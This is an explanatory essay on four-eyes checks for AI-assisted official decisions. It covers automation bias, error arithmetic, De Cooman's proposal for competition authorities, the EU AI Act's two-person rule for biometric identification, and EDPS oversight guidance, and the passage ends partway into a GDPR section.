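# Four-eyes checks on AI-assisted decisions: a second person approves the decision and its reasons

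## What a four-eyes check is and what it is meant to prevent

A four-eyes check is a rule that a decision takes effect only after a second person (hence "four eyes") has approved it. Banks and accounting departments have long used such rules, mainly to prevent fraud. More recently, legal scholars have proposed one for official decisions that people prepare with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), to keep officials from approving whatever the system recommends without scrutinizing it.

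In that version of the check, one official, the drafter, works with the AI output to prepare the decision and writes the statement of reasons, which sets out the facts and legal grounds for the decision. A second official, the approver, must then accept, change or reject both. *Whose Bias Is It, Anyway?* (De Cooman, 2024) defines the check so that approval has to cover the reasons as well as the result.

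### Origins in dual control

Bank supervisors treat the four-eyes principle as a basic part of internal control. The *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) list four forms of it: segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. Segregation of duties means different people carry out the steps of one transaction, so the trader who agrees a deal cannot also send the money. BIS wants banks to prevent misuse such as embezzlement and unauthorised trading, or to catch it early.

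ACT Wiki's *Four eyes*, a reference page of the Association of Corporate Treasurers, states the aim a little more broadly. It says that no employee should be able both to commit and to conceal fraud or errors in the ordinary course of work, and that the principle applies to accidents as well as intentional acts. But the reasoning behind the principle fits fraud much better than honest error. *Separation of Duties*, a guideline from the Missouri state government's Office of Administration, justifies the control on the grounds that two people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone. A clerk who wants to steal needs an accomplice, and asking for one is risky.

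Four-eyes checks have a mixed record even against fraud. *Ensuring regulatory compliance in banking and finance through effective controls* (Engdahl, 2014) examined cases from Swedish banking and finance in which reviewers neglected to check their colleagues' work. Loyalty to those colleagues, gullibility and dependence on them played a large part, and the neglect did not interfere with the reviewers' own work. Engdahl concludes that the second signatory needs some autonomy from the first. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested a four-eyes rule on the briber's side in a laboratory bribery game. The rule made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

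### A mistake that two honest people can share

An official in a benefits office might receive an AI system's proposal to refuse a claim because the claimant's income appears to be above the legal limit. But the system has treated a one-off back payment of wages as if it arrived every month, and the claimant is entitled to the benefit.

If the official accepts the refusal, that is overreliance, which means accepting an automated output that is wrong. It stems from automation bias, the human tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, distinguishes two kinds of error caused by this bias. In an error of commission, the person acts on bad advice, as the official does by refusing the claim. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alert,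 as the official would by overlooking a disability supplement that the AI output never mentioned.

Underreliance is the opposite failure, rejecting a correct automated output. If the income figure had been right, an official who distrusted the system and granted the claim would have paid someone who was not entitled to the money.

Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without examining its merits, whether or not the proposal is right. An official who rubber-stamps the proposals of a system that makes few errors will be right nearly all the time, which is one reason the habit is hard to spot. Researchers face the same difficulty. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only where a person first judged the case correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Where the person's first judgement already matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell reliance from independent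 agreement. A benefits office normally keeps no record of what its official thought before seeing the proposal, so its files can't show whether the official relied on it.

A conscientious official may accept a bad refusal because, as De Cooman points out, departing from the system's recommendation requires a well-argued written explanation, while the reasons for following it are easier to write. The official may also reasonably fear being the one who got it wrong, since the system is right more often than not. Romeo and Conti add that undue trust grows as checking becomes harder, and tracing a monthly income figure back to the payslips is tedious.

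All of these pressures affect the approver too. Both people believe the same income figure, so an error in it can pass the check without any concealment or collusion. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The design researcher Don Norman gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, which had redundant hydraulic lines that all ran through one part of the fuselage. An accident destroyed that part and every line in it. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that added safeguards help only if they are truly independent of the existing ones, and that they seldom are. In the benefits office, the two officials' judgements are not independent because both rely on the AI proposal.

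This matters for policy because governments already rely heavily on human checks. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that most research finds people unable to do the oversight these policies require. He also warned that requiring oversight gives a false sense of security and lets agencies shift the blame for algorithmic harm onto junior staff. Adding a second official addresses Green's criticisms only if that official has a different position, information or task from the first. Otherwise neither official can do the oversight, and the agency may trust the result more because two people approved it.

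### Working together, blinded or open

Two officials can share a case in several ways, and studies of "a second person" often concern quite different ones.

The two colleagues can review the claim and the AI proposal together, talking as they go. This brings out doubts early, but the more confident colleague may settle the question before the other has looked at the payslips.

In a blinded second check, the second official receives the claim without seeing what the first decided. The office compares the two results and sends disagreements to arbitration, a set procedure for settling them. Blinding keeps the first official's decision from influencing the second's. If both officials see the same AI proposal, however, it can still influence both, so an agency that wants two independent opinions would also have to withhold the proposal, at least at the start.

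In an open second check, the second person has seen the first person's result. Approving a draft is always an open check, because nobody can approve a statement of reasons without reading it. The approver knows both the system's answer and the drafter's before judging the claim, and in the example both answers are to refuse it.

An office could soften this by asking approvers to reach their own view from the claim before they open the draft. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, weighed a similar choice for a specialist who reads X-rays with a computer aid that marks suspicious spots. Looking at the films before consulting the marks better protects the specialist's judgement from the machine, but looking at both together is faster and saves labour. The researchers doubted that specialists told to look at the films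 alone first would reliably do so, and thought they might slip into the quicker routine without noticing. An approver with a queue of drafts faces much the same temptation.

### How the second official should help

The case for a four-eyes check rests on three mechanisms, and each has a plausible way of failing.

One reason to have a second person approve a decision is that they have no stake in the draft. People who have put effort and reputation into a course of action are reluctant to contradict it, which De Cooman discusses as commitment bias. Combined with the habit of reading new evidence as support for an existing view, this produces tunnel vision, in which an investigator settles on a conclusion and interprets everything else in light of it. An approver who did not build the case for refusal loses nothing personally by dropping it. This seems right, but a person can also inherit a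 mistake without having any stake in it. De Cooman describes diagnostic momentum, a term from medicine for continuing a plan that someone else started without reconsidering it, particularly when that person is senior. The Swedish cases also suggest that an approver with no stake in the file may still have an interest in getting along with the drafter.

The check should also make the drafter more careful before the approver sees the decision. An official who knows that a colleague will go through the income calculation has a reason to go through it first. But the drafter may also relax, expecting somebody else to catch any errors. Psychologists call this social loafing, when people make less effort on a task because others share responsibility for it. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) starts from the view that a person's motivation in a backed-up system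 depends on how reliable that person believes the other parts to be. On this view, drafters take less care when they trust the approver than when they think the approver is careless. Norman describes a related habit of taking more risks once a backup is in place, as when drivers with seat belts go faster. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on whether drafters ever hear about the errors that approvers find, and whether those errors have consequences for them.

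Finally, written reasons give the approver something to test. De Cooman notes that an administrative decision in EU law has to explain the facts, the relevant law and how the two connect. Where an official has used AI, the decision should also explain how much weight the official gave the recommendation. For the benefit claim, the drafter would have to state the monthly income, cite the limit and explain why the payment counts as regular income. An honest drafter would find that explanation hard to write for a one-off payment. If the drafter writes only that the system recommended refusal, the approver has no reasons to examine and a good ground for sending the draft back.

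Reasons help less when the facts they rely on are wrong. Suppose the draft contains the wrong monthly income figure, but is correct that this figure exceeds the limit. An approver who reads only the draft will find the reasoning sound and miss the error, which is visible only in the payslips. So the approver needs access to the original evidence and time to use it. Norman warns that when safety measures obstruct the work, the most dedicated staff are often the ones who find a way round them. An approver may therefore rubber-stamp decisions because they want claimants to get an answer this week, rather than out of laziness.

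### The arithmetic of two checks

How much a second official adds depends on detection rates. A detection rate is the share of wrong proposals that a checker notices. Assuming that the officials correct every error they notice and introduce no new ones:

**Wrong decisions left = wrong proposals × (1 − drafter's detection rate) × (1 − approver's detection rate on what the drafter missed)**

Suppose an AI system proposes refusing 1,000 claims and 50 of those proposals are wrong. These numbers and the rates below are made up for illustration.

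| Situation | Drafter detects | Approver detects, of what the drafter missed | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 40% | no approver | 30 |
| Approver as sharp on the remaining errors | 40% | 40% | 18 |
| Approver mostly agrees with the draft | 40% | 10% | 27 |
| Approver mostly agrees, and the drafter relaxes | 25% | 10% | about 34 |

In the bottom row, the two officials together let through 50 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 33.75 wrong proposals, more than one careful official working alone. With an approver who detects 10% of errors, two officials do worse than one careful official once the drafter's detection rate falls below one third. If the approver detects 40%, the drafter could stop checking altogether and the office would be no worse off than with one careful official.

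This can happen with other numbers too. *Redundancy and Reliability* presents a formal model in which everyone on a checking team puts in less effort each time a member is added, and the larger team can end up less reliable than the smaller one. Whether it does depends on how much work people save by checking a little less carefully.

A figure of 40% for one person is within the range that recent work suggests, though that range is wide. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. People who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. Reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings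 made when a defendant does not respond. They relied on some incorrect recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes. Both results concern a first checker working with AI output, so neither gives a rate for the approver.

That rate can be much lower than the rate an official achieves when tested alone. Suppose two officials, tested separately, each detect 40% of errors. If the errors that one misses are no harder than average for the other, 18 of the 50 wrong decisions will remain after both have checked. But suppose instead that 25 of the errors are visible to anyone who reads the file with care, and each official catches 80% of those. The other 25 are invisible to both, perhaps because the payslip that would reveal them is missing. Each official still detects 40% overall. The drafter leaves 5 visible errors and 25 invisible ones, and the approver catches 4 of the visible ones, so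 26 wrong decisions remain. The approver detected only 4 of the 30 errors that got past the drafter, or about 13%, without either official making less effort.

Strigini and colleagues express this with a covariance term, which measures how far the same cases are hard for both checkers. If two checkers judge each case separately, the chance that both miss an error is the product of their individual miss rates plus the covariance. In the example that is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.16 = 0.52, or 26 out of 50. A negative covariance would mean that each tends to catch what the other overlooks, which is what an agency should want from a second person. An open check can lead the approver to catch even fewer errors, because reading the draft may influence how the approver sees even the visible ones.

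Safety engineers have long allowed for this. A standard technique for estimating human error adjusts the failure probability of a second action for the influence of the one before it, using five levels from zero dependence to complete dependence. Yang and Park set out to revise this technique in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. If two officials each detect 40% of wrong decisions, zero dependence leaves 18 undetected, while complete dependence leaves 30, the same number as with no approver.

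The formula also omits the 950 correct proposals, which an approver can wrongly overturn. If the drafter passed them all on and the approver reversed 1%, the office would make nine or ten new errors. An approver who detects 40% of the remaining errors removes 12, so the new errors nearly cancel the gain. An approver who detects 10% removes only 3, so the total number of wrong decisions rises. Wrongful refusals and wrongful grants also have different consequences. A wrongful refusal may leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a wrongful grant costs public money, and an agency might accept several wrongful grants to avoid one wrongful refusal.

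## The proposal for competition authorities: one body drafts, another approves

The fullest argument for a four-eyes check on AI-assisted decisions comes from competition law, which forbids firms to fix prices or divide customers among themselves. Jerome De Cooman, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, first outlined the idea in *Outsmarting Pac-Man with Artificial Intelligence* (De Cooman, 2023) and developed it a year later in *Whose Bias Is It, Anyway?* He defines the check as requiring A to approve both B's decision and B's statement of reasons, citing a footnote in *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (Fink and Finck, 2022), an article on EU bodies' duty to explain AI-assisted decisions.

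Under this definition, A could be a colleague at the next desk, a separate department or a judge. De Cooman wants A to be someone outside the investigating team, an idea he takes from the way some competition authorities already work.

### From a price pattern to a dawn raid

Cartels are secret, so authorities often have to wait for a customer to complain or for a member to confess in return for a lower fine. In cartel screening, authorities instead search market data for signs of collusion. De Cooman distinguishes structural from behavioural screening. Structural screening looks for markets where a cartel would be easy to run, such as those with few sellers, stable demand and high barriers to new entrants. Behavioural screening looks for suspicious conduct, such as prices that hardly vary, or a sharp fall in price followed by a sharp rise.

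Developers train a machine-learning model on past episodes known to be collusive or competitive, then apply it to new data. If a market has too few known episodes, they can use data from a comparable market, such as the one for the same product in another region. De Cooman puts the reliability of AI-driven screening above 80%, compared with at most 50% for traditional statistical models.

Suppose a model flags five concrete suppliers in one region because their prices are nearly identical and have hardly moved for two years. They may be running a cartel, or they may all buy cement from the same plant under a long fixed-price contract. Screening can't distinguish between these explanations because it detects a departure from normal competition but not its cause. In the *Woodpulp* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves collusion only if collusion is the only plausible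 explanation. So an authority must investigate after a flag, and it can prosecute only if the investigation rules out innocent explanations.

The investigation of the concrete suppliers might start with a dawn raid, an unannounced inspection of their offices. The authority can't ask for their cost data first, because that would warn them. De Cooman wants a second look at flags above all when they lead to a raid, because raids are highly intrusive and can be traumatic for a firm's staff.

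Like the benefits official, an investigator may hesitate to overrule a system that is usually right. But most of a model's flags can be wrong even if it classifies most markets correctly. If 50 of 1,000 markets contain a cartel (a made-up share), and the model correctly classifies 80% of those markets and 80% of the competitive ones, it flags 40 markets with cartels and 190 without. Only 40 of its 230 flags, about one in six, point to a real cartel. An official who thinks each flag is 80% likely to be right badly overestimates the evidence, and an approver with the same belief will make the same mistake.

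The model can also miss cartels. De Cooman notes that the animal feed phosphates cartel began when prices were not falling, so a search for the price falls that often precede cartels would have missed it. The training data make misses more likely, since they contain only cartels that authorities have discovered. A four-eyes check on raids cannot catch these misses, because without a flag there is no draft decision to approve. If an authority also used the model to drop cases, a second person would need to check those decisions too.

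### What the statement of reasons is for

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and the Charter of Fundamental Rights would require the European Commission to give reasons for a decision to raid the concrete suppliers. According to *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Access to Justice* (Fink, 2021), these reasons must be clear enough for a court to review whether the decision is lawful, and must give the people affected enough information to see whether it may contain an error and to challenge it.

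For a dawn raid, the Commission must describe the suspected infringement and the market concerned, and it must hold information that gives it reasonable grounds for suspicion. A decision can meet the first requirement and fail the second, as De Cooman shows with two cases about electric cables, *Nexans* and *Prysmian*. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, accepted that the Commission had made clear that its decisions covered all electric cables. But it found that the Commission had not shown reasonable grounds for an inspection that broad. A second official who read only the text of those decisions might well have approved them.

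Reasons can also be too brief or general. In *HeidelbergCement*, the Court of Justice annulled a Commission demand for information because its reasons were "excessively succinct, vague and generic". De Cooman expects a court to take the same view of a raid whose only stated ground is that the AI system recommended it. If the court annuls the raid decision, the Commission can't rely on the evidence collected in the raid.

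Fink describes two ways AI strains the duty to give reasons. Some systems are so complex that nobody, including their designers, can tell exactly which variables produced a result, so an official may be unable to explain a flag. Automation bias can also leave a decision with reasons that amount to "because the machine said so". An approver can't explain an opaque model any better than the drafter can, but can still send the draft back.

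To counter automation bias, Fink suggests requiring authorities to explain how they considered other available information or alternative outcomes. Here, the drafter would have to look for innocent explanations of the flat prices and say why they were less likely than a cartel. Galetta and Hofmann, in *Evolving AI-based Automation* (2023), want the reasons to state which data went into the individual decision and how they relate to the outcome. They think this would help people more than a general account of how the software works. They also doubt that an officer who only "pushes the final button" can double-check a largely automated procedure, because the officer would have to search all the relevant databases by hand and would rarely have time. A second officer has the same problem unless the file lists the data.

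The law here is unsettled. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* concludes that the duty to give reasons is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear. Neither EU data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps when the paper was written, and the courts may be slow to fill them too. Fink points out that judges look only for manifest errors where an EU body has wide discretion. In damages cases, they have sometimes excused an authority for reasonably relying on another authority's assessment, and she thinks the same idea could extend to AI. If it did, following the system's advice might become a defence, and officials would have less reason to question that advice.

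### How France and Belgium divide the work

In France, the Investigation Service is independent of the Board, which takes the decisions. According to De Cooman, the service decides whether to open a case and gathers the evidence. It sends the firms a statement of objections, which sets out the accusations, and lets them study the case. It then writes a report, to which they can reply, and drafts a final report for the Board. The Board reviews the case, hears the firms and decides.

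Belgium has had a similar division since 2013. The investigating arm of its competition authority, the Auditorat, decides whether to open a case. If it concludes that a firm has broken the law, it drafts a decision with reasons and sends it to the firm and the Competition College. The Auditorat then hands the case over to the College, which decides whether to impose a sanction. The College can adopt the Auditorat's reasons by referring to them, add to them, or give different ones. Under the Belgian Competition Authority's *Code of Economic Law*, a new College forms for each case.

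The Belgian procedure is closer than the French one to a four-eyes check as De Cooman defines it, because the College starts from a draft decision and its reasons, while the French Board starts from a report and takes its own decision.

The College also has far fewer files than a benefits office. The Belgian Competition Authority's *Rapport annuel 2021* lists four decisions in infringement cases that year. A College imposed a fine in two, and the Auditorat closed the other two. The Auditorat also decided 17 merger cases under a simplified procedure, while a College decided one other merger case. So even in Belgium, the authority kept the second body for a few large cases.

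### The argument by analogy

De Cooman bases his proposal for AI on this division of labour. He sees a particular risk of commitment bias at the Commission, where the team that investigates and prosecutes a case also helps judge it. Officials there may also have a career interest in taking decisions, since one lawyer he quotes observed that promotions come from taking them and not from declining to. The French and Belgian systems leave the judgement to people who took no part in the investigation.

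De Cooman thinks an AI flag can produce the same tunnel vision, because officials accept it as the first plausible explanation and stop looking for others. He therefore proposes a similar remedy, in which an independent team checks that the investigators did not rely too heavily on the flag. He accepts that this would lengthen proceedings but thinks it worth the time if it keeps a court from annulling the raid.

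The claim about separation is plausible, though he supports it with legal commentary and offers no figures on whether divided authorities drop more weak cases than unified ones. Applying it to AI is more doubtful. A newcomer lacks the commitment that comes from having worked on a case, but can still trust a model because of its reputation. A College member who has heard that the model is 80% reliable may trust its flag on the concrete suppliers as much as the investigator did, or more, having never seen the model fail.

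Having a separate body approve the decision could still help after the model flags a case. An investigator who trusted the model too much at the start may be defending months of work a year later, and by then the overreliance has become commitment to the case. A newcomer is well placed to resist the pressure to defend that work. Experiments are needed to establish whether a second person also weakens trust in a model that both people use. A footnote in De Cooman's article lists three studies of whether aircrews or teams avoid automation errors better than individuals, but he does not discuss their results.

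### What the College would check, and when

Much also depends on how the second body understands its job. In a July 2014 decision quoted by De Cooman, the Belgian College stated that it meant only to check whether the auditor's data were accurate, consistent, complete and reliable. In that case, which concerned wholesale electricity, the College fined the energy company Electrabel two million euros for abusing a dominant position, according to Marty's *De la difficile caractérisation des abus d'exploitation sur les marchés de gros*. The case did not involve cartels or AI, and one sentence from the decision may not describe the College's usual practice.

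That sentence would be too narrow as a standard for reviewing AI flags, though. It would cover the wrong income figure in the benefit claim, because that was an error in the data. But the data on the concrete suppliers may be accurate. Their prices were flat and nearly identical, and the mistake would be to conclude that the firms had a cartel. In a judgment that Galetta and Hofmann quote, the Court of Justice set a wider test for the EU courts. Judges must ask whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and then whether it can support the conclusions drawn from it, which is the question an approver of AI flags most needs to ask.

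Timing is a bigger difficulty. De Cooman expects the check to be easy to introduce in divided authorities, with the College scrutinising how the investigators used the screening. But the College receives a case only after the investigation, when any raid is long over. Under the Belgian Competition Authority's guidelines on dawn raids, *Lignes directrices Perquisitions* (2025), an investigating judge must authorise a raid beforehand, so Belgian raids already have an approver from outside the authority. Under an earlier law, the president of the Competition Council gave this authorisation. The president did so in the case of the telecoms company Belgacom, whose dispute over seized documents came before Belgium's constitutional court (Cour constitutionnelle, 2011).

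The College would also see an unrepresentative selection of flags, because it receives a draft only when the Auditorat has concluded that there was an infringement. If a raid on the concrete suppliers turned up nothing but a cement contract, the Auditorat would presumably close the case and the College would never learn that the flag was wrong. Its members would mostly see flags that had led the Auditorat to find an infringement, and might come to trust the model too much. The College also hears appeals against Auditorat decisions, such as one by an association of car body repairers in the Belgian Competition Authority's *Décision n°ABC-2024-RPR-41* (2024), but a firm whose case has just been closed has little reason to appeal.

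To stop a raid based on a bad flag, the second person has to review the flag before the raid. At that stage nobody can ask the firms for their side, so the approver has only the flag and whatever the investigators have collected to support it. By the time the French Board decides, the firms have seen the accusations and had several chances to answer them, and the concrete suppliers would surely have produced their contract. De Cooman recommends a "fresh set of eyes", but the Board and the College may be useful in good part because they can weigh a defence. An authority could partly make up for the missing defence by assigning someone to argue for an innocent explanation before each raid.

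If the College were involved earlier, a member who had approved a raid would have a stake in its success when making the final decision. The Belgian system tries to prevent this kind of commitment. Because a new College forms for each case, Belgium might avoid the problem by using different members for the raid and the final decision, but it would need more people.

### A larger role for the Hearing Officer

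The Commission has no separate College, and De Cooman considers it unrealistic to split its competition department in two. He also expects officials to resist having their work re-examined. He proposes instead to extend the role of the Hearing Officer, an official independent of the investigating team who protects the rights of firms in competition proceedings.

The post of Hearing Officer grew out of complaints about the Commission's combined powers. Before 1982, the director in charge of a case generally also presided over the oral hearing, and the accused firms could not see the whole file. The Commission created the post to make hearings more objective. In 1994 the officer gained the power to decide disputes over deadlines, access to the file and business secrets. In 2001 the Commission attached the post to the Commissioner for Competition to strengthen its independence from the department,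 and since 2011 the officer has also protected procedural rights during investigations. De Cooman sees checking AI recommendations as a natural next step.

The Hearing Officer could check that officials are trained to spot where and when automation bias occurs. This training would go beyond the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires. De Cooman would also let the officer require investigators to explain how they considered other information and other possible outcomes, as Fink had suggested. The officer's mandate already covers investigations, so the officer could do this before a raid.

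But De Cooman's plan may not meet his own definition of a four-eyes check. He writes that the Commission would still choose its cases and take the final decision, with the Hearing Officer providing more robust oversight. He does not give the officer the power to stop a raid, so the officer could only advise, and a team in a hurry could note the objection and go ahead. To make the officer an approver, the Commission would have to change its rules to require the officer's consent for any raid based on an AI flag.

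The officer would also need economists and access to the model and its data. The post has dealt mainly with procedure, but it takes economics to judge whether five firms have an innocent reason for charging the same price. Without that help, the officer could confirm that the investigators had considered a shared cement supplier, but could not tell whether they were right to dismiss it.

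## European rules and guidance that call for a second person

No European law requires the check De Cooman proposes, in which a second official approves both a decision and its reasons. The closest binding rule, in the EU's AI Act, covers only systems that recognise people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Data protection authorities recommend a second person in more cases but do not require one. Dutch courts have had to decide whether a decision still counted as automated when two employees had approved it.

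### The two-person rule for biometric identification

Biometric identification establishes who someone is by comparing their physical features with those of people in a database. It is remote, roughly, when it works at a distance and without the person's active involvement. Suppose a football stadium lawfully uses cameras to compare visitors' faces with photographs of banned fans, and the system reports a match for a man at the gate. Under Article 14(5) of the Act, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, also requires both people to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

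The rule covers any action or decision based on the match, so the stadium would need two confirmations whether it stopped the man for questions or turned him away. One refusal blocks the action, so the Act needs no procedure for settling disagreements between the two stewards. The meaning of "separately" is unclear. On a loose reading, the second steward could look at the images after seeing that the first had accepted the match, since each would still have verified it. On a stricter reading, the second steward would have to judge without knowing the first one's answer, as in a blinded second check.

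The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must build the safeguard into the system or specify one for the stadium, which the Act calls the deployer, to carry out. For instance, the system could hold back the alert at the gate until two people have confirmed the match under different logins.

*Recital 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that the two people can come from one organisation or several, and that one of them can be the person operating the system. The operator can therefore make the first verification and a colleague the second. The recital also says that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it "could be sufficient" for the system to record both verifications automatically in its logs. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but impose no duties of their own.

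Such a log proves that two people confirmed the match, but it doesn't show what they compared or why they thought the faces matched. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that experts could still examine the time stamps of oversight decisions for signs of inattention. If the second confirmation regularly comes two seconds after the first, the second steward is probably approving matches without checking them.

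### The exemption for police and border authorities

The two-person rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Commission's 2021 draft had no such exemption. It was added in 2022, while the member states were negotiating their position in the Council of the EU. In October the Czech government, which chaired the talks, proposed a fourth version of the text. Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions*, citing Euractiv, says this version extended the exemption from the "four-eye principle". That wording suggests an earlier version already had a narrower exemption. The Czech text also excused public authorities in these fields from registering high-risk systems in an EU database, and it widened the exemptions for defence and national security. The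 change to the two-person rule seems to have been part of a broader effort to leave security agencies more freedom.

The Act doesn't define "disproportionate". A government might argue that a wanted person will have left the station before a second officer has looked at the match, or that a small border post has only one officer on duty at night. Only EU or national law can grant the exemption, so a police chief can't drop the second check simply because a shift is short of staff. The article gives no criteria for such a law and doesn't require another safeguard in place of the second person.

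The recital justifies the exemption by the "specificities" of these fields but doesn't name any. It justifies the two-person rule by the significant consequences of an incorrect match. Those consequences are surely worse when a match leads to an arrest than when it makes a football fan lose an afternoon, so the exemption can remove the protection where it is most needed.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, the technical standards companies need to demonstrate compliance were not ready. Cooley also says that a provider can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, without new obligations, if its design does not materially change. The firm gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for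 public authorities.

### Why two people, and not one or three?

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, criticised the draft Act for not explaining why two overseers are better than one for biometrics in particular. The recital in the final Act only partly answers this criticism. Its remark about incorrect matches explains why the Act should demand a stricter check, but a wrongful refusal of benefits can be just as serious, and the Act does not require a second person in those cases.

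Laux also doubts that two people will judge much better than one. Groups can outperform individuals when their members' mistakes cancel out, but he considers two people almost always too few for this, and thinks the Act should add a third if it aims at better judgement. For example, if each person judges 80% of matches correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, three people who decide by majority will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). Two people have no majority when they disagree. If they settle disagreements by tossing a coin, they will be right 80% of the time (0.64 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.80), the same as one person alone.

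Article 14(5) doesn't set up a vote, however. It gives each person a veto, and a veto works differently. With the same made-up figures:

| Who has to confirm | False matches acted on | True matches acted on |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 80% |
| Both of two people | 4% | 64% |
| A majority of three people | about 10% | about 90% |

Two people who each have a veto stop more false matches than three people who vote, but they also discard over a third of the true ones. The stadium might accept this if it thinks turning away an innocent visitor is worse than admitting a banned one. Losing true matches would matter much more to police searching for a violent suspect, which is perhaps the best argument for calling the rule disproportionate in their case. The 4% is optimistic, because the same blurred image will often mislead both people.

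Laux reads the rule more favourably, as a guard against bad incentives. He cites the criminologist John Braithwaite, who argued that a jury has twelve members instead of one partly because some jurors may be corruptible. A steward who wanted to confirm a doubtful match out of spite would need an accomplice, as with dual control in banks.

The rule works less well against incentives that both people share. Laux's examples include lack of time and boredom, and a colleague from the same office faces the same queue and has the same employer. Someone from another organisation would be a better safeguard. Recital 73 allows this but doesn't require it.

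### Awareness of automation bias

No two-person rule applies to most high-risk systems, including those that help to decide on education, credit or public services. For all high-risk systems, Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In a benefits office, this might amount to a paragraph in the manual or a warning on the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this requirement as a mere duty to notify.

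Laux and Ruschemeier also think the Act is wrong to give the duty concerning automation bias to the provider alone. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but workload and working conditions also influence the bias, and the benefits office controls those. Article 26(2) obliges the office to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the office should share the duty as far as it controls the causes. Since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they would also require measures that make the bias less likely.

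A court would struggle to enforce this. One wrongful refusal rarely proves automation bias. Psychologists usually demonstrate the bias in experiments with many decisions, and re-enacting an office's work for a trial would be slow and expensive. People also disagree about the right answer for some decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert testimony about the conditions in which the official worked.

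A provider anxious to comply could also overcorrect. Automation bias is the only bias the Act names, so the provider might design a system that makes officials too suspicious of correct outputs.

A two-person rule is much easier to enforce because checking compliance only requires looking for two confirmations in the log. This may be part of its appeal to lawmakers. But a provider and a stadium can comply fully even if neither steward looks properly at the photographs.

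### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends a second person for a wider range of decisions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a sequential version of the four-eyes principle, which is an open second check, and a parallel version, which is a blinded check.

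The EDPS considers the sequential version well suited to high-stakes administrative decisions, where there is time to deliberate, and the parallel version to fast, safety-critical work such as air traffic control. But blinding would help a benefits office too, and it is easiest to do where there is time to deliberate. The EDPS claims that a second person catches occasional mistakes and weakens individual biases, but its report does not test this with two people who use the same AI system.

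The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, has three items that apply the principle. More than one user should independently oversee decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as disciplinary proceedings or the withdrawal of funds. The institution should have a formal procedure for disagreements, with a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, escalation to senior management. It should also document how often its operators agree and disagree.

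The word "independently" fits the parallel version better than the sequential one. An institution that wants to meet this requirement with an open check would at least have to give the approver the original evidence and the freedom to reject the draft.

The tie-breaker is also meant for disagreements between a person and a "high-confidence" system, where it could discourage officials from rejecting wrong proposals. An official who accepts a confident but wrong proposal can close the case at once, while one who rejects it may have to defend the rejection to a superior. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives an example from Polish job centres, where the system recorded every change and staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors.

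Disagreement rates are hard to interpret on their own. In the earlier example of 1,000 benefit claims, assume that neither approver rejects a correct draft. The approver who detects 40% of the remaining errors then agrees with 98.8% of drafts, and the one who detects 10% agrees with 99.7%. A manager who doesn't know how many drafts are wrong can't tell from these figures which approver is doing the job properly.

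The EDPS checklist suggests regularly planting artificial errors, where this harms nobody, and measuring how quickly and accurately operators respond. An office could estimate the approver's detection rate directly by planting errors in finished drafts. The checklist also includes workload limits and periodic tests of how operators decide without the system.

The EDPS offers the checklist to EU institutions as a self-assessment aid, and no institution has to follow it. The EDPS notes that the checklist is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool".

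### Meaningful human intervention under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, doesn't call for a second person, but an organisation might hope that adding one would help it comply. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents. The article also doesn't apply if a human plays a real part in the decision, which lawyers call meaningful human intervention.

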